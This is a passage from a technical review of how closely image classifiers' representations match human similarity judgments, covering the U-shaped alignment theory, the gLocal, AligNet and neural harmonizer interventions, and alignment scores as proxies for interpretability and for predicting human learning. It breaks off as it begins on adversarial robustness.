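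Sucholutsky and Griffiths extend the argument to robustness. They predict the same U-shaped relationship between alignment and robustness to distribution shift, provided that the shift doesn't affect the teacher. They define adversarial examples as the objects on which teacher and student disagree most, and prove that a more aligned student disagrees less on them on average, so robustness to these examples only increases with alignment.

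### The test on 491 models

To test the theory, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers from a public library with the human similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. Those ratings cover the six sets of 120 photographs described earlier and include more than 425,000 judgments from about 1,200 people. For each model, they computed the Pearson and Spearman correlations with the human ratings and the share of triplets on which the model and people agreed, then averaged each measure over the six sets.

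They measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100 by training a simple classifier on each model's frozen representations of between 1 and 80 examples from each of the 100 classes. They measured robustness on three sets of unusual images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify, ImageNet-R shows the classes as paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

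The simplest comparison is between the five models with the highest alignment, the five closest to the average and the five with the lowest. By Pearson alignment, their accuracies were:

| Test images | Highest five | Middle five | Lowest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.93% | 10.26% | 30.89% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.57% | 39.16% | 51.33% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.06% | 26.90% | 38.11% |

Few-shot learning followed the same pattern. The most aligned models did far better than the others however many examples they were given, and the least aligned models did better than those in the middle. Ranking the models by triplet agreement, the quantity in the theorem, gave the same order but smaller differences. On ImageNet-A, for example, the most aligned group scored 44.56%, the middle group 18.35% and the least aligned group 29.99%.

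These group averages make no allowance for how good the models are in general. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy correlates at between 0.81 and 0.86 with accuracy on the three robustness sets, so the middle five may simply be weaker classifiers. The researchers corrected for this in a second analysis, which used all 491 models. They transformed each alignment score $x$ into

$$z^2 = \left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

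where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the models. The result is large for models far from the average in either direction. They then correlated it with each kind of performance while holding ImageNet accuracy constant.

All the correlations were positive and statistically significant. For Pearson alignment, they were 0.239 on ImageNet-A, 0.166 on ImageNet-R and 0.191 on ImageNet-Sketch, so alignment accounted for 3% to 6% of the variance in robustness. It accounted for more of the variance in few-shot learning, about 20% when models had one example per class.

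The effect was weaker on images less like the ones used to measure alignment. It was weaker on small grey pictures of clothing and weaker still on handwritten digits. That is reasonable, since agreeing with people about animals and furniture shouldn't help much with telling a 4 from a 9. ImageNet accuracy also barely predicted one-shot learning performance on these images, with correlations of 0.10 on the clothing and 0.07 on the digits.

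### Whether any model is on the left side of the U

In the theory, low alignment helps only when agreement falls below one half, and above that point more alignment is always better. The left side of the U therefore requires models that reverse human judgments more often than not, for example by placing a terrier closer to a truck than to a spaniel. A model that ignores what people see as similar would agree with them about half the time and should be the worst learner.

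The text of the paper doesn't report the lowest triplet agreement among the 491 models. It mentions models with alignment near 0.5, but not which of the three measures that refers to, and this makes a big difference. If similarities are roughly normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of $r$ corresponds to agreement on a share of triplets of about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 therefore means agreement on about two thirds of the triplets. Agreement would fall below one half only if the correlation were negative.

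Other studies suggest that negative correlations are unlikely. *Words are all you need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) tested 569 models from the same library on three of the same six image sets. The 30 best families of image models had average correlations between 0.47 and 0.66, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 66% to 73% of triplets. These figures leave out the worst models, but studies that reported low scores found none below chance. The 12 networks that Roads and Love tested agreed with people on 65% to 75% of comparisons of the same kind. Even the vision transformers with the lowest odd-one-out scores in Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison were slightly above chance.

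We should also expect this because almost any network gives two nearly identical photographs nearly identical representations, and people judge them to be alike too. A network would have to be quite unusual to agree with people about such easy cases and still reverse most of their other judgments. Noise in the human ratings can't produce reversal either, since it moves agreement towards one half but not past it.

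If all the models agree with people more than half the time, the good performance of the lowest five counts against the theorem. Suppose the middle models agree with people on 62% of triplets and the lowest on 55%. The capacities are about 0.042 and 0.007, so by the formula the lowest models should need nearly six times as many answers, but in the experiment they learned faster. To match a student at 62%, a model on the left side would have to agree with people on 38% of triplets or fewer.

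The $z^2$ test can't settle this, because it measures distance from the average model rather than from one half. It would detect a U around any average, including one at 65% agreement, where the theory predicts a steady rise. Even without a U, $z^2$ would still correlate positively with performance if performance were flat up to the average and rose after it. The evidence for the left side of the U is the overall shape of the scatter plot and a comparison between the middle and lowest groups, which have five models each and are not corrected for ImageNet accuracy.

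A better test would be easy to run, since the models and the human ratings already exist. It would plot few-shot accuracy against triplet agreement and fit separate slopes below and above an agreement of one half. If no models fell below one half, the theorem's most surprising prediction would remain untested.

### Model families and the shape of the curve

Something other than the theorem may explain the pattern. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that models of the same design tend to cluster. Almost all of the MobileNets, small networks built for phones, have low to medium alignment and learn poorly from few examples. The NFNets have high alignment and learn fairly well. All the BEiT models, vision transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, have very low alignment and learn very well.

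Only four of the 491 models are BEiT models. If all four are among the five least aligned, the left side of the U largely reflects BEiT. BEiT is trained differently from most other models in the library, which could make it both a good learner and a poor match for human similarity ratings. Marjieh and colleagues found that agreement with people rose slightly with ImageNet accuracy across all their models (correlation 0.26), but they had already singled out BEiT and EfficientNet as exceptions with high accuracy and low agreement.

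As in the earlier comparisons, the statistics are also less certain because many of the models are related, including more than 30 versions of EfficientNet. If the sample carried only as much information as 60 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the ImageNet-A correlation of 0.239 would run from about −0.02 to 0.47, which includes zero. The interval for the one-shot result would still exclude zero. Twenty percent of the variance implies a correlation of about 0.45, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.63.

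The ImageNet-A results, the most striking in the study, are a further problem. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat these photographs as adversarial examples, for which their theorem predicts steady improvement with alignment. But the five least aligned models scored three times as high as the middle five. They point out that classification error is a crude measure of disagreement between representations, so the U-shape from ordinary classification might appear here too. That may be right, but then the result can't count as a successful prediction. In the correlations over all models, squaring the alignment scores weakened the relation with ImageNet-A but slightly strengthened the relations with the other two sets.

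Conflicting results can be explained without a U-shaped relation between alignment and performance. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) studied alignment between models of different kinds of data. When the two kinds of data shared most of their information, more aligned models performed better. As the researchers increased the amount of information found in only one of them, the relation first reversed and then largely disappeared. If something similar holds for people and vision models, alignment would help on tasks that depend on what people notice and wouldn't help, or might even hurt, on other tasks. This is only an analogy, but it explains both positive and negative relations without assuming that any model reverses human judgments.

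### From the game to real classifiers

Even if some models reversed human judgments, an ordinary classifier might not benefit. Bob does well at a flip rate of 0.9 because he knows about the flips and corrects for them. The classifiers in the experiment were not set up to do this. With one example per class, a linear classifier mostly assigns a new image to the class whose example it resembles. In a thoroughly reversed representation, images of the same class would lie far apart, so the classifier would usually choose the wrong class. It might find a better rule with many examples, but the theory is about learning from a few.

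The proof also has a gap between its lower bounds on the number of answers each student needs and its conclusion that the student with the higher bound needs more. A lower bound only rules out smaller numbers. If Bob needs at least 20 answers and his classmate Carol at least 80, Bob could still need 100 and Carol 90. The conclusion would follow if both students could get close to their bounds. Codes that come close to capacity exist, but they assume a sender who can encode the message in any way, whereas Alice can only answer questions about triplets.

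The noisy line is a simplification because it flips each answer independently, whereas real disagreements between a model and people follow patterns. A model that gives too much weight to dark backgrounds will get many comparisons involving dark photographs wrong, and repeating a triplet won't help because both representations stay the same. But one correction can fix many patterned errors at once, as when a classifier learns to ignore the background. Two models with the same flip rate can therefore need very different numbers of labels.

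Besides, a model can classify a new object without locating it among all the others, because only some triplets matter for a label, mainly those that compare members of the same class with members of other classes. The class-boundary triplets from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* are much like these, and ImageNet classifiers did well on them despite scoring close to chance on coarse triplets. A model with poor overall alignment may therefore have a low flip rate on the triplets that matter for learning a class. This would explain how such a model can learn quickly, while preserving the most plausible part of the theory, that a model needs fewer labels when it agrees with the teacher.

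The account explains less about the original puzzle. Models with low alignment classify ImageNet accurately after training on more than a million labelled examples. In the theory, misalignment only increases the number of answers that a student needs, and that many labels would be enough for almost any flip rate other than exactly one half. So the theorem allows accurate classifiers with low alignment but doesn't predict which models will be accurate.

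Sucholutsky and Griffiths report a weak U-shaped relationship between alignment and ImageNet accuracy in their models. The earlier results don't follow that shape closely. In the comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues, AlexNet was by far the least accurate of the networks tabulated earlier but had one of the higher alignment scores, and CLIP had middling alignment and high accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that the networks that best matched human judgments of distorted images were mediocre classifiers. If the relationship were U-shaped, they should have been among the best.

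### Sufficient but not necessary

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often "a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data, robustness and good generalization. The claim that high alignment isn't necessary is well supported, because BEiT models learn well with very low alignment and one such family is enough to show it. This holds whether or not the curve is a U, and whether BEiT agrees with people on 40% or 60% of triplets.

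It is harder to show that alignment is sufficient for better few-shot learning, because the most aligned models may do well for another reason. In the study, training first on the larger ImageNet-21K seems to raise both alignment and few-shot learning, as does distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another. Either could improve both without one causing the other. Other changes affected only one of them. Deeper ResNets had higher alignment but were no better at few-shot learning, while a later variant called ResNet-RS was better at few-shot learning but no more aligned. If alignment alone were sufficient for better learning, the deeper ResNets should have improved.

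The researchers also limit the claim to tasks that people set or can solve easily. For problems such as protein folding, they argue, a model should match the physical laws involved rather than human intuitions. In their later paper, they exempt one property, the ability to learn human values, from the U-shaped pattern. They argue that this ability requires human-like representations, so low alignment would not be enough.

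Sucholutsky's later papers present the U-shaped relationship as an established finding. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey with Sucholutsky as first author, cites it as evidence that more alignment does not always improve performance, but doesn't test it again.

### Compatibility with shared structure

The U-shaped account is mostly about how much a model agrees with people overall and how many labels it then needs, while the shared-structure explanation is mostly about which parts of a model's representation agree with people and whether accurate models have those parts in common. The two fit together well on the right side of the U. If the dimensions that models share with people distinguish kinds of objects, a model that gives those dimensions more weight should need fewer examples to learn a new kind.

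The theorem and the shared-structure explanation differ on why some models with low alignment perform well. In the theorem, these models succeed because they consistently reverse human judgments. In the shared-structure explanation, they contain human-like structure but give it too little weight, which a classifier can correct.

The reweighting experiments support the second view. Reweighting can strengthen or suppress a direction's contribution to similarity, but it can't make that direction count against similarity. It still brought low-scoring models, including CLIP, much closer to people, which suggests that they already had human-like structure. Nobody seems to have tried this with BEiT, which would be the most informative case.

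Mahner and colleagues found that models with few shared dimensions tended to agree with people less, again with no sign of a reversal. One would expect this if those models contained less human-like structure or more structure of their own.

The two accounts also imply different practical advice. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that raising a model's alignment can harm it if the model ends up in the middle range, and that when high alignment is out of reach, it may be better not to try. If low-alignment models instead contain human-like structure but give it too little weight, increasing that weight modestly needn't do harm. Comparing the 491 models can't show which prediction is right, because they differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in alignment. Testing the predictions would take experiments that change a single model's alignment and measure its performance before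 and after.

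## What happens to performance when alignment is raised on purpose

Since 2022, several groups have made models agree more closely with human judgments and measured how performance changed. They found it fairly easy to raise alignment, but the effect on performance depended on the method and on which human judgments they used.

### Reweighting without losing fine distinctions

Linear transformations that bring models closer to human odd-one-out choices can make them much worse at other tasks. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) first fitted a transformation to the THINGS choices, constrained only by a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting. As in the earlier reweighting experiments, a large CLIP model then agreed with people much more often. But its average few-shot accuracy, with five labelled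 examples per class, fell from 67.7% to 47.6%.

The likely reason is that THINGS triplets mostly require broad distinctions, so the penalty shrinks directions that separate similar classes. In the toy model, dividing the second number by ten gives the dog and the cat a cosine similarity of 0.995, which makes the truck an even clearer odd one out. A classifier would then need weights of 10 and −10 on that number, instead of 1 and −1, to separate the two animals as well as before, and such large weights are hard to learn from five examples per class.

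Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore designed the gLocal transform ("global-local"), which changes the broad arrangement of images but keeps close neighbours close. It multiplies each representation by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector, choosing both to minimize

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W-\bar{w}I\rVert^2.$$

$L_{\text{global}}$ is small when the new similarities are higher for the pairs that people matched. To compute $L_{\text{local}}$, the researchers convert each ImageNet image's similarities to all the others into probabilities, so that close neighbours get the highest values. They then penalize differences between these probabilities before and after the transformation. The last term keeps $W$ close to a uniform rescaling, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries. The constants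 $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the relative weights of the three terms.

After the gLocal transform, 76.3% of ImageNet validation images kept their nearest neighbour, compared with 12.2% after the unconstrained one. The two transformations raised alignment almost equally, but their effects on performance were very different:

| Model and measure | Original | Unconstrained | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
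| CLIP ResNet-50, odd-one-out | 52.8% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, few-shot learning | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, anomaly detection | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| CLIP large, odd-one-out | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| CLIP large, few-shot learning | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| CLIP large, anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

In anomaly detection, the model has examples of one class, such as cats, and must flag images of anything else. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50%.

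The gains were largest on tasks with broad classes. Entity-13, a few-shot test, sorts ImageNet's classes into 13 groups and evaluates the classifier on members of each group that were absent from its training examples. The large CLIP model's score rose from 65.3% to 71.9% on this test, but only from 72.2% to 73.0% on the 100 finer classes of CIFAR-100. Two other CLIP models, trained on a different collection of captioned images, lost about half a percentage point on CIFAR-100.

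The local term in the formula seems less important than the name gLocal suggests. A version without it, which only kept $W$ close to a uniform rescaling, gave average few-shot accuracies within 0.6 points of gLocal's for all four CLIP models. The human choices did matter, since the CLIP models performed slightly worse than they had originally when the researchers replaced each person's choice with one of the other two images and fitted gLocal again.

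The results were much poorer for networks trained only on ImageNet. All four tested improved on Entity-13, where ResNet-50 gained ten points, but all four got worse on CIFAR-100, scenes and textures. Their anomaly detection also got worse on nearly every dataset. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that these networks may not represent the concepts people use, in which case no linear transformation could recover them.

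### How AligNet retrains a network

Retraining the whole network could add the missing structure, but THINGS alone is a poor training set because its millions of human choices cover so few images. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that networks trained directly on these choices were nearly always worse than the original networks at learning ImageNet's classes from one example each. Its solution, AligNet, uses a model of human judgment to label many more images.

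The researchers first built this model, called the teacher, by taking a large version of SigLIP and fitting a linear transformation to the THINGS data. For the targets, they used VICE, the model fitted directly to the human data, to estimate how likely people were to match each of the three pairs in a triplet. Using these probabilities instead of people's individual choices lets two pairs with almost equal chances count as nearly tied. The transformation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.

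Next, the researchers computed the teacher's transformed representations of ImageNet's training images and grouped them into clusters of similar images. They sampled ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. They used the teacher's similarities for the three pairs in each triplet to give each pair a probability $p$, so a triplet's label might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of a single answer.

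The last step transfers these judgments to another pretrained model, the student. The student's own similarities give the probabilities $q$, and training adjusts all its weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p\log\frac{p}{q} + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

averaged over triplets. The sum is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. The second term penalizes movement away from the student's original weights $\theta_0$, to preserve what it has already learned. Google DeepMind (2025), where much of the work took place, says that the variety of the new dataset solved the overfitting problem and allowed the students to reorganize more deeply.

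The students' alignment rose sharply and varied much less from model to model. The large vision transformer trained on ImageNet went from 34.8% to 60.8% on THINGS, and all seven students ended between 59% and 63%. On the coarse triplets in Levels, all seven matched the majority answer more often than individual people did. Alignment on fine triplets improved for six of the seven, although random THINGS triplets contain almost no fine comparisons.

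Raising one kind of alignment by up to 26 points had little effect on another kind, agreement with people about distorted images. On BAPPS, a dataset of blurred, compressed and otherwise altered patches, the students' scores for each type of distortion moved by less than two points, and some fell. This test used early layers, where AligNet training changes the representations least.

### AligNet's effect on performance

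The researchers tested one-shot learning, with a single labelled example per class, on ten datasets that included birds, flowers and scenes. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose by a factor of 2.7.

AligNet also improved accuracy when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. In the four BREEDS benchmarks, a classifier might learn the class "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognize poodles. All the students improved on all four benchmarks, and those with the lowest initial accuracy gained the most. Accuracy on ImageNet-A also rose, by up to 9.5 points.

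The effects on ordinary classification were smaller. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations before and after AligNet and tested them on several versions of ImageNet. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across all models and test sets, but a 5.6-point average gain on ImageNet-A raised that figure. On the ordinary test images with corrected labels, the average gain was 1.5 points. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on corrupted images and artistic renditions. SigLIP 2, a newer version, gained almost nothing in these tests and sometimes lost accuracy.

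For the base-sized vision transformer, the paper's supplement lists 75.7% on the standard validation images without AligNet and 77.6% with it. The first figure comes from another group's survey, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. Even if AligNet caused all of it, two points is small compared with the 26-point gain in odd-one-out accuracy.

### Human structure or extra training

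The one-shot gains might come from the teacher's general knowledge, since it was a powerful model trained on far more images than some of the students. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not fitted to human judgments, and named this version UnAligNet.

UnAligNet, which used no human choices, produced most of the one-shot gains. Students of the human-aligned teacher did significantly better statistically, but the difference was much smaller than that between AligNet and the original models. The 32 improvements out of 40 are therefore stronger evidence for the value of learning from a strong teacher than for the value of human judgments. The comparison may understate the effect of alignment, because UnAligNet also raised alignment in some students. The base-sized vision transformer rose from 34.9% to 47.5% on THINGS under UnAligNet, compared with 60.5%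 under AligNet.

Random triplets gave consistently worse one-shot results than triplets sampled from clusters. Sampling triplets with ImageNet's class labels worked as well as clustering. Part of the benefit may therefore come from showing the student which images belong together, which ordinary category labels can also do.

The better evidence that human structure affects performance comes from BREEDS. The teacher's original network improved on all four benchmarks when the researchers trained it on AligNet. Its own transformed representations had supplied the labels, so a superior teacher can't explain the gain. Exposure to ImageNet and the sampling of triplets could have contributed, and the paper's UnAligNet comparison covers one-shot learning rather than BREEDS.

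An experiment confirmed that the two kinds of training lead models to arrange images differently. The researchers picked 200 pairs of ImageNet images, each pair from a single category, on which the AligNet and UnAligNet versions of a vision transformer disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the two images in each pair were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet model's similarities and at −0.12 with the UnAligNet model's. Because the researchers chose pairs with extreme disagreement, these figures exaggerate how much the models differ on typical images.

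Perhaps the most informative control was a vision transformer trained from random weights only on AligNet triplets. It nearly matched the pretrained students on THINGS and fully matched them on two of the BREEDS benchmarks, but it reached only about 27% in one-shot learning on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. A network can evidently have a very human-like broad arrangement and still be poor at telling 1,000 classes apart. The same may be true of the networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on eight classes.

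### Training networks on the regions people choose

Models can also be made more human-like without using similarity judgments. Fel and colleagues trained networks to classify ImageNet pictures while relying on the same parts of each picture as the players of ClickMe. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to the usual classification objective for differences between the network's importance map and the human one. It compares the maps at several resolutions, from fine detail to broad layout, using only the regions that each map marks as more important than average. Images without a human map count only towards classification.

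A vision transformer trained this way went from 28.7% to 72.6% agreement with the human maps, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet-B0 became much more human-like but hardly more accurate. The harmonized transformer also became more like people in the experiment with partly hidden animals, which wasn't part of its training. The measure there was how quickly accuracy rose as more of the important regions became visible.

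The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in alignment. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet-50 reached their published accuracies when trained with the same settings but without the human maps. They don't describe the same check for the transformer, which benefited most, so some of its four-point gain could come from the settings. Linsley and colleagues, who later applied the method to six networks, call it only a partial solution to the divergence between networks and people.

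### Judgments about pose, colour and number

People can also judge similarity between pictures with the same general content. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, used NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 synthetic triplets in which people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference picture. The variations differ in pose, layout, colour and the number of objects, and the dataset includes only triplets on which all the raters agreed. If $d_1$ is the model's distance from the reference to the variation people chose, and $d_2$ its distance to the other, training minimizes

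$$\max(0,\ 0.05 + d_1 - d_2).$$

Sundaram and colleagues trained a small number of added weights in each model, using a loss that is zero once the chosen variation is closer by at least 0.05. They then tested each model on many tasks.

Counting improved most consistently. The researchers estimated the number of objects in a picture from the pictures with the most similar representations, and the error fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one benchmark, CLIP's average error fell from 1.09 objects to 0.81. The models also got better at matching a garment in a customer's snapshot to the shop's photograph of it. CLIP's first result was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%, and a combination of three models improved from 13.5% to 23.4%. Results were more mixed for marking out objects pixel by pixel, where 16 of 20 comparisons improved, and for estimating depth, where 27 of 36 did.

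Classification was the main exception. Sundaram and colleagues found no improvement on most standard classification datasets and frequent losses on natural images, including flowers and pet breeds. They suggest that NIGHTS training makes it harder to separate categories that look alike. For example, a classifier has to distinguish two flower species that may look very similar to a person when photographed in the same pose.

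The researchers repeated the training with the same number of triplets from other sources to test whether any kind of human judgment would have helped. Training on THINGS made counting and garment retrieval worse, while BAPPS and triplets built from ImageNet's labels had little effect. The THINGS result fits what Muttenthaler and colleagues saw in nearest neighbours, where their unconstrained transformation seemed to discard pose, colour and the number of objects. These details matter little when people compare objects as different as a lizard and a teapot.

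The stage of training at which human judgments are used may also matter. Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Beginning With You*, used the judgments in NIGHTS to set the starting weights of a CLIP image encoder, then trained it on captioned images. The resulting model classified images better without labelled examples than a model with ordinary starting weights. The later training might restore fine distinctions that training on NIGHTS had weakened, which can't happen when the human judgments come last.

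Other interventions have raised alignment without affecting the main task. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) trained video models on people's judgments of how similar social scenes are. In one model, the share of variance in human judgments explained rose from 4.3% to 16.0%, which is about three quarters of the maximum possible given the noise in the data. The training left action recognition intact.

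Some gains occur on tasks close to what the intervention trains directly. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that aligned models help identify from brain recordings what a person is looking at, a task whose data reflect human perception. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (October 2026) describes models that predict brain activity and were tuned to one person's judgments of image similarity. The tuning brought 6.2% of image pairs into agreement with that person but took 3.5% out, so even personalized training produced only a modest net gain.

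### What the experiments imply for each explanation

Raising alignment helps most when a system uses distances between images directly, as in retrieval, counting and anomaly detection, or when it has few labels. It helps much less when a classifier can learn from the full ImageNet training set. The weighting explanation predicts this difference, because a classifier with enough data can correct the weights. The gLocal results on CLIP support this explanation more directly, because the transformation is linear, so the structure that improved few-shot learning must already have been there with too little weight.

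The problem seems different for networks trained only on ImageNet, which probably do lack some of the cues people use, as the rival explanation holds. Linear reweighting mostly harmed their performance, whereas AligNet, which can change what a network represents, often improved it considerably. The harmonizer results are evidence against a stronger version of the rival explanation, in which networks need cues unfamiliar to people to be accurate.

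The level of detail in the human judgments largely determines which tasks benefit. Training on THINGS judgments helps with broad classes, while training on NIGHTS judgments helps with counting and finding the same object again. Either can harm fine-grained classification unless the training includes a safeguard. AligNet and gLocal have one, which may be why they improved classification where NIGHTS training often didn't.

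Most of the evidence goes against the claim that human-like structure makes models accurate. The large ImageNet transformer classified well although its odd-one-out choices were close to chance, and the network trained only on AligNet showed the opposite pattern. The unconstrained transformation keeps the structure that predicts human choices and suppresses much of the rest, and it lowered CLIP's few-shot accuracy by 20 points. That structure is therefore not enough for classification. These experiments don't rule out that accurate models share finer dimensions that THINGS barely measures, or that removing the broad dimensions would hurt performance.

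The same comparison is a problem for the theory behind the U-shaped curve, which ties few-shot performance to overall agreement with people. The unconstrained and gLocal versions of the large CLIP model agree with people equally often on THINGS, but their few-shot accuracies differ by 22 points. AligNet's gains are compatible with the right side of the U but don't test the left side, because none of the students started below chance.

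## When an alignment score can stand in for useful behaviour

Once researchers have collected human judgments, they can compute a model's alignment score quickly, whereas testing how the model behaves in use can be slow and expensive. An engineer might want to use the score as a proxy for those tests. The score is a poor proxy for ImageNet accuracy, but it could still predict other things. Researchers have compared alignment scores with how well a model predicts human learning, how easily people can interpret its features and how well it withstands adversarial images.

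The formula that converted correlations into agreement on triplets also converts the correlation between score and behaviour into the probability that the higher-scoring of two models behaves better. If score and behaviour are both roughly normally distributed, this probability is 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 67% for 0.5 and 86% for 0.9. These figures apply to two models picked at random. For two models with nearly equal scores, the probability is close to 50%.

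### Predicting how people learn

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks in which people had to learn hidden rules from THINGS photographs. In one, 91 people gave each pictured object to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes and were told after each choice whether they were right. In the other, 82 people chose between two pictures and then saw how many points each was worth. Each rule depended on a single property: how metallic, food-related or animal-like an object was. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalize from the start, and they learned the rules within a few trials.

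The researchers gave the same pictures to 86 pretrained models, including some language models, which received the object's name instead. At each trial, they fitted a linear model to the representations of the earlier pictures and used it to predict the answer for the next one. They then measured how well these predictions matched the person's actual choices, mistakes included:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

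$L$ is the negative log-likelihood of people's choices, which is small when the model gives those choices high probability. A model that does no better than guessing scores 0.

CLIP models took the first seven places in the first task and the first six in the second. Several predicted people's choices better than the human-derived dimensions that the researchers had used to create the rules. Models with more parameters also predicted people better (correlation 0.48), although size had made no difference to odd-one-out accuracy. Demircan and colleagues then compared their results with existing alignment scores:

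| Alignment score | Correlation with predicting people's choices |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS, after reweighting | 0.61 |
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS, original | 0.54 |
| Similarity ratings from Peterson and colleagues | 0.35 |
| Judgments in NIGHTS | None found |
| Match with the ClickMe maps | −0.48 |

With a correlation of 0.54, choosing the model with the higher odd-one-out score would be right about 68% of the time. That is close to a best case, because the learning tasks used the same collection of photographs and the researchers had derived the rules from odd-one-out judgments. Choosing by the ClickMe maps would mean picking the worse model about two times in three.

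Training models to be more human-like didn't reliably help either. Demircan and colleagues compared three kinds of human-aligned model with their original versions: harmonized networks, models with the gLocal transform, and DreamSim, which other researchers had trained on NIGHTS. None of the methods consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse. Harmonization and gLocal raised average accuracy on the tasks, but gLocal's gain is hard to interpret because its training used the same THINGS judgments that the rules came from.

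### Choosing between two models

Suppose an engineer needs a model for a photo organizer that learns a user's categories from a few examples. Two candidates have the same architecture and were trained on the same 15 million captioned photographs. One was trained with SimCLR, which ignores the captions, and the other with CLIP's method, which matches photographs with their captions. Demircan and colleagues compared such models at several sizes.

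The engineer could choose by how closely each model's representation matches the 49 dimensions that other researchers had derived from people's odd-one-out choices. Across all the models studied, this match, measured with CKA, correlated at 0.67 with how well a model predicted people's choices, so choosing the model with the closer match should pick the better predictor about 73% of the time. The SimCLR model has the closer match. It also separates the object classes in THINGS more cleanly, which was also associated with better predictions across the models.

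In the direct test, CLIP was more accurate on the learning tasks and better at predicting people's choices. One likely reason is that CKA compares the whole arrangement of images, so the directions with the most variance dominate the score, whereas each learning task depends on a single property that a linear model can weight more heavily. Differences in model size and training data may also explain some of the 0.67 correlation, but these two candidates have the same size and training data.

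The direct test wasn't very demanding, since each person saw 120 pictures in one task and 60 pairs in the other. An engineer with a specific use in mind could often run a similar test with a few hundred labelled pictures and wouldn't need the alignment score.

### How easily people can interpret a model's features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can work out what a vision transformer is responding to in an image, which doctors or safety inspectors may want to know. They tested six models: two classifiers trained on labels, plus CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They broke down each model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity at each place in an image using at most 38 features from a dictionary of several thousand.

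For each feature, participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps of where it was active. In one experiment, they clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph, and in the other, they described it in words. Clicks were scored from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. Descriptions were scored on how well they fitted the feature's images according to a CLIP model, and on how much different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

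The base-sized label-trained transformer had a click score of 86, while DINOv2 and SigLIP had only about 71. ImageNet accuracy was not significantly related to any of the three interpretability measures. But agreement with people on the broad comparisons in THINGS correlated with all three at 0.84 or 0.85. Agreement on fine comparisons, in either Levels or NIGHTS, was not significantly related to interpretability. Agreement with the image regions that people attend to was not either, and correlated at only 0.14 with the click scores.

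With only six models, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.98. Colin and colleagues also tested 15 correlations between alignment and interpretability, and the three significant ones would not remain significant after the usual correction for that many tests. The click scores and the fit of the descriptions correlated at least as strongly with how tightly a feature's activity concentrates in one part of the image as they did with alignment. Six models are too few to tell whether broad alignment matters separately from this concentration.

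Four designs appear both here and in the Levels table from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*: the small and base-sized label-trained transformers, SigLIP and DINOv2. Their ranking by coarse score in that table is the exact reverse of their ranking by click score. Yet Colin and colleagues report a positive, though not significant, correlation of 0.71 between coarse Levels scores and click scores. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of the transformers, or different layers. Until someone explains the discrepancy, choosing an interpretable model by its coarse alignment score would be unwise.

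### Resistance to adversarial images

The tiny changes in an adversarial image don't fool people, so more human-like models might resist them better. An attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the model's error $L$ on an image $x$ with label $y$ as large as possible, without altering any pixel by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

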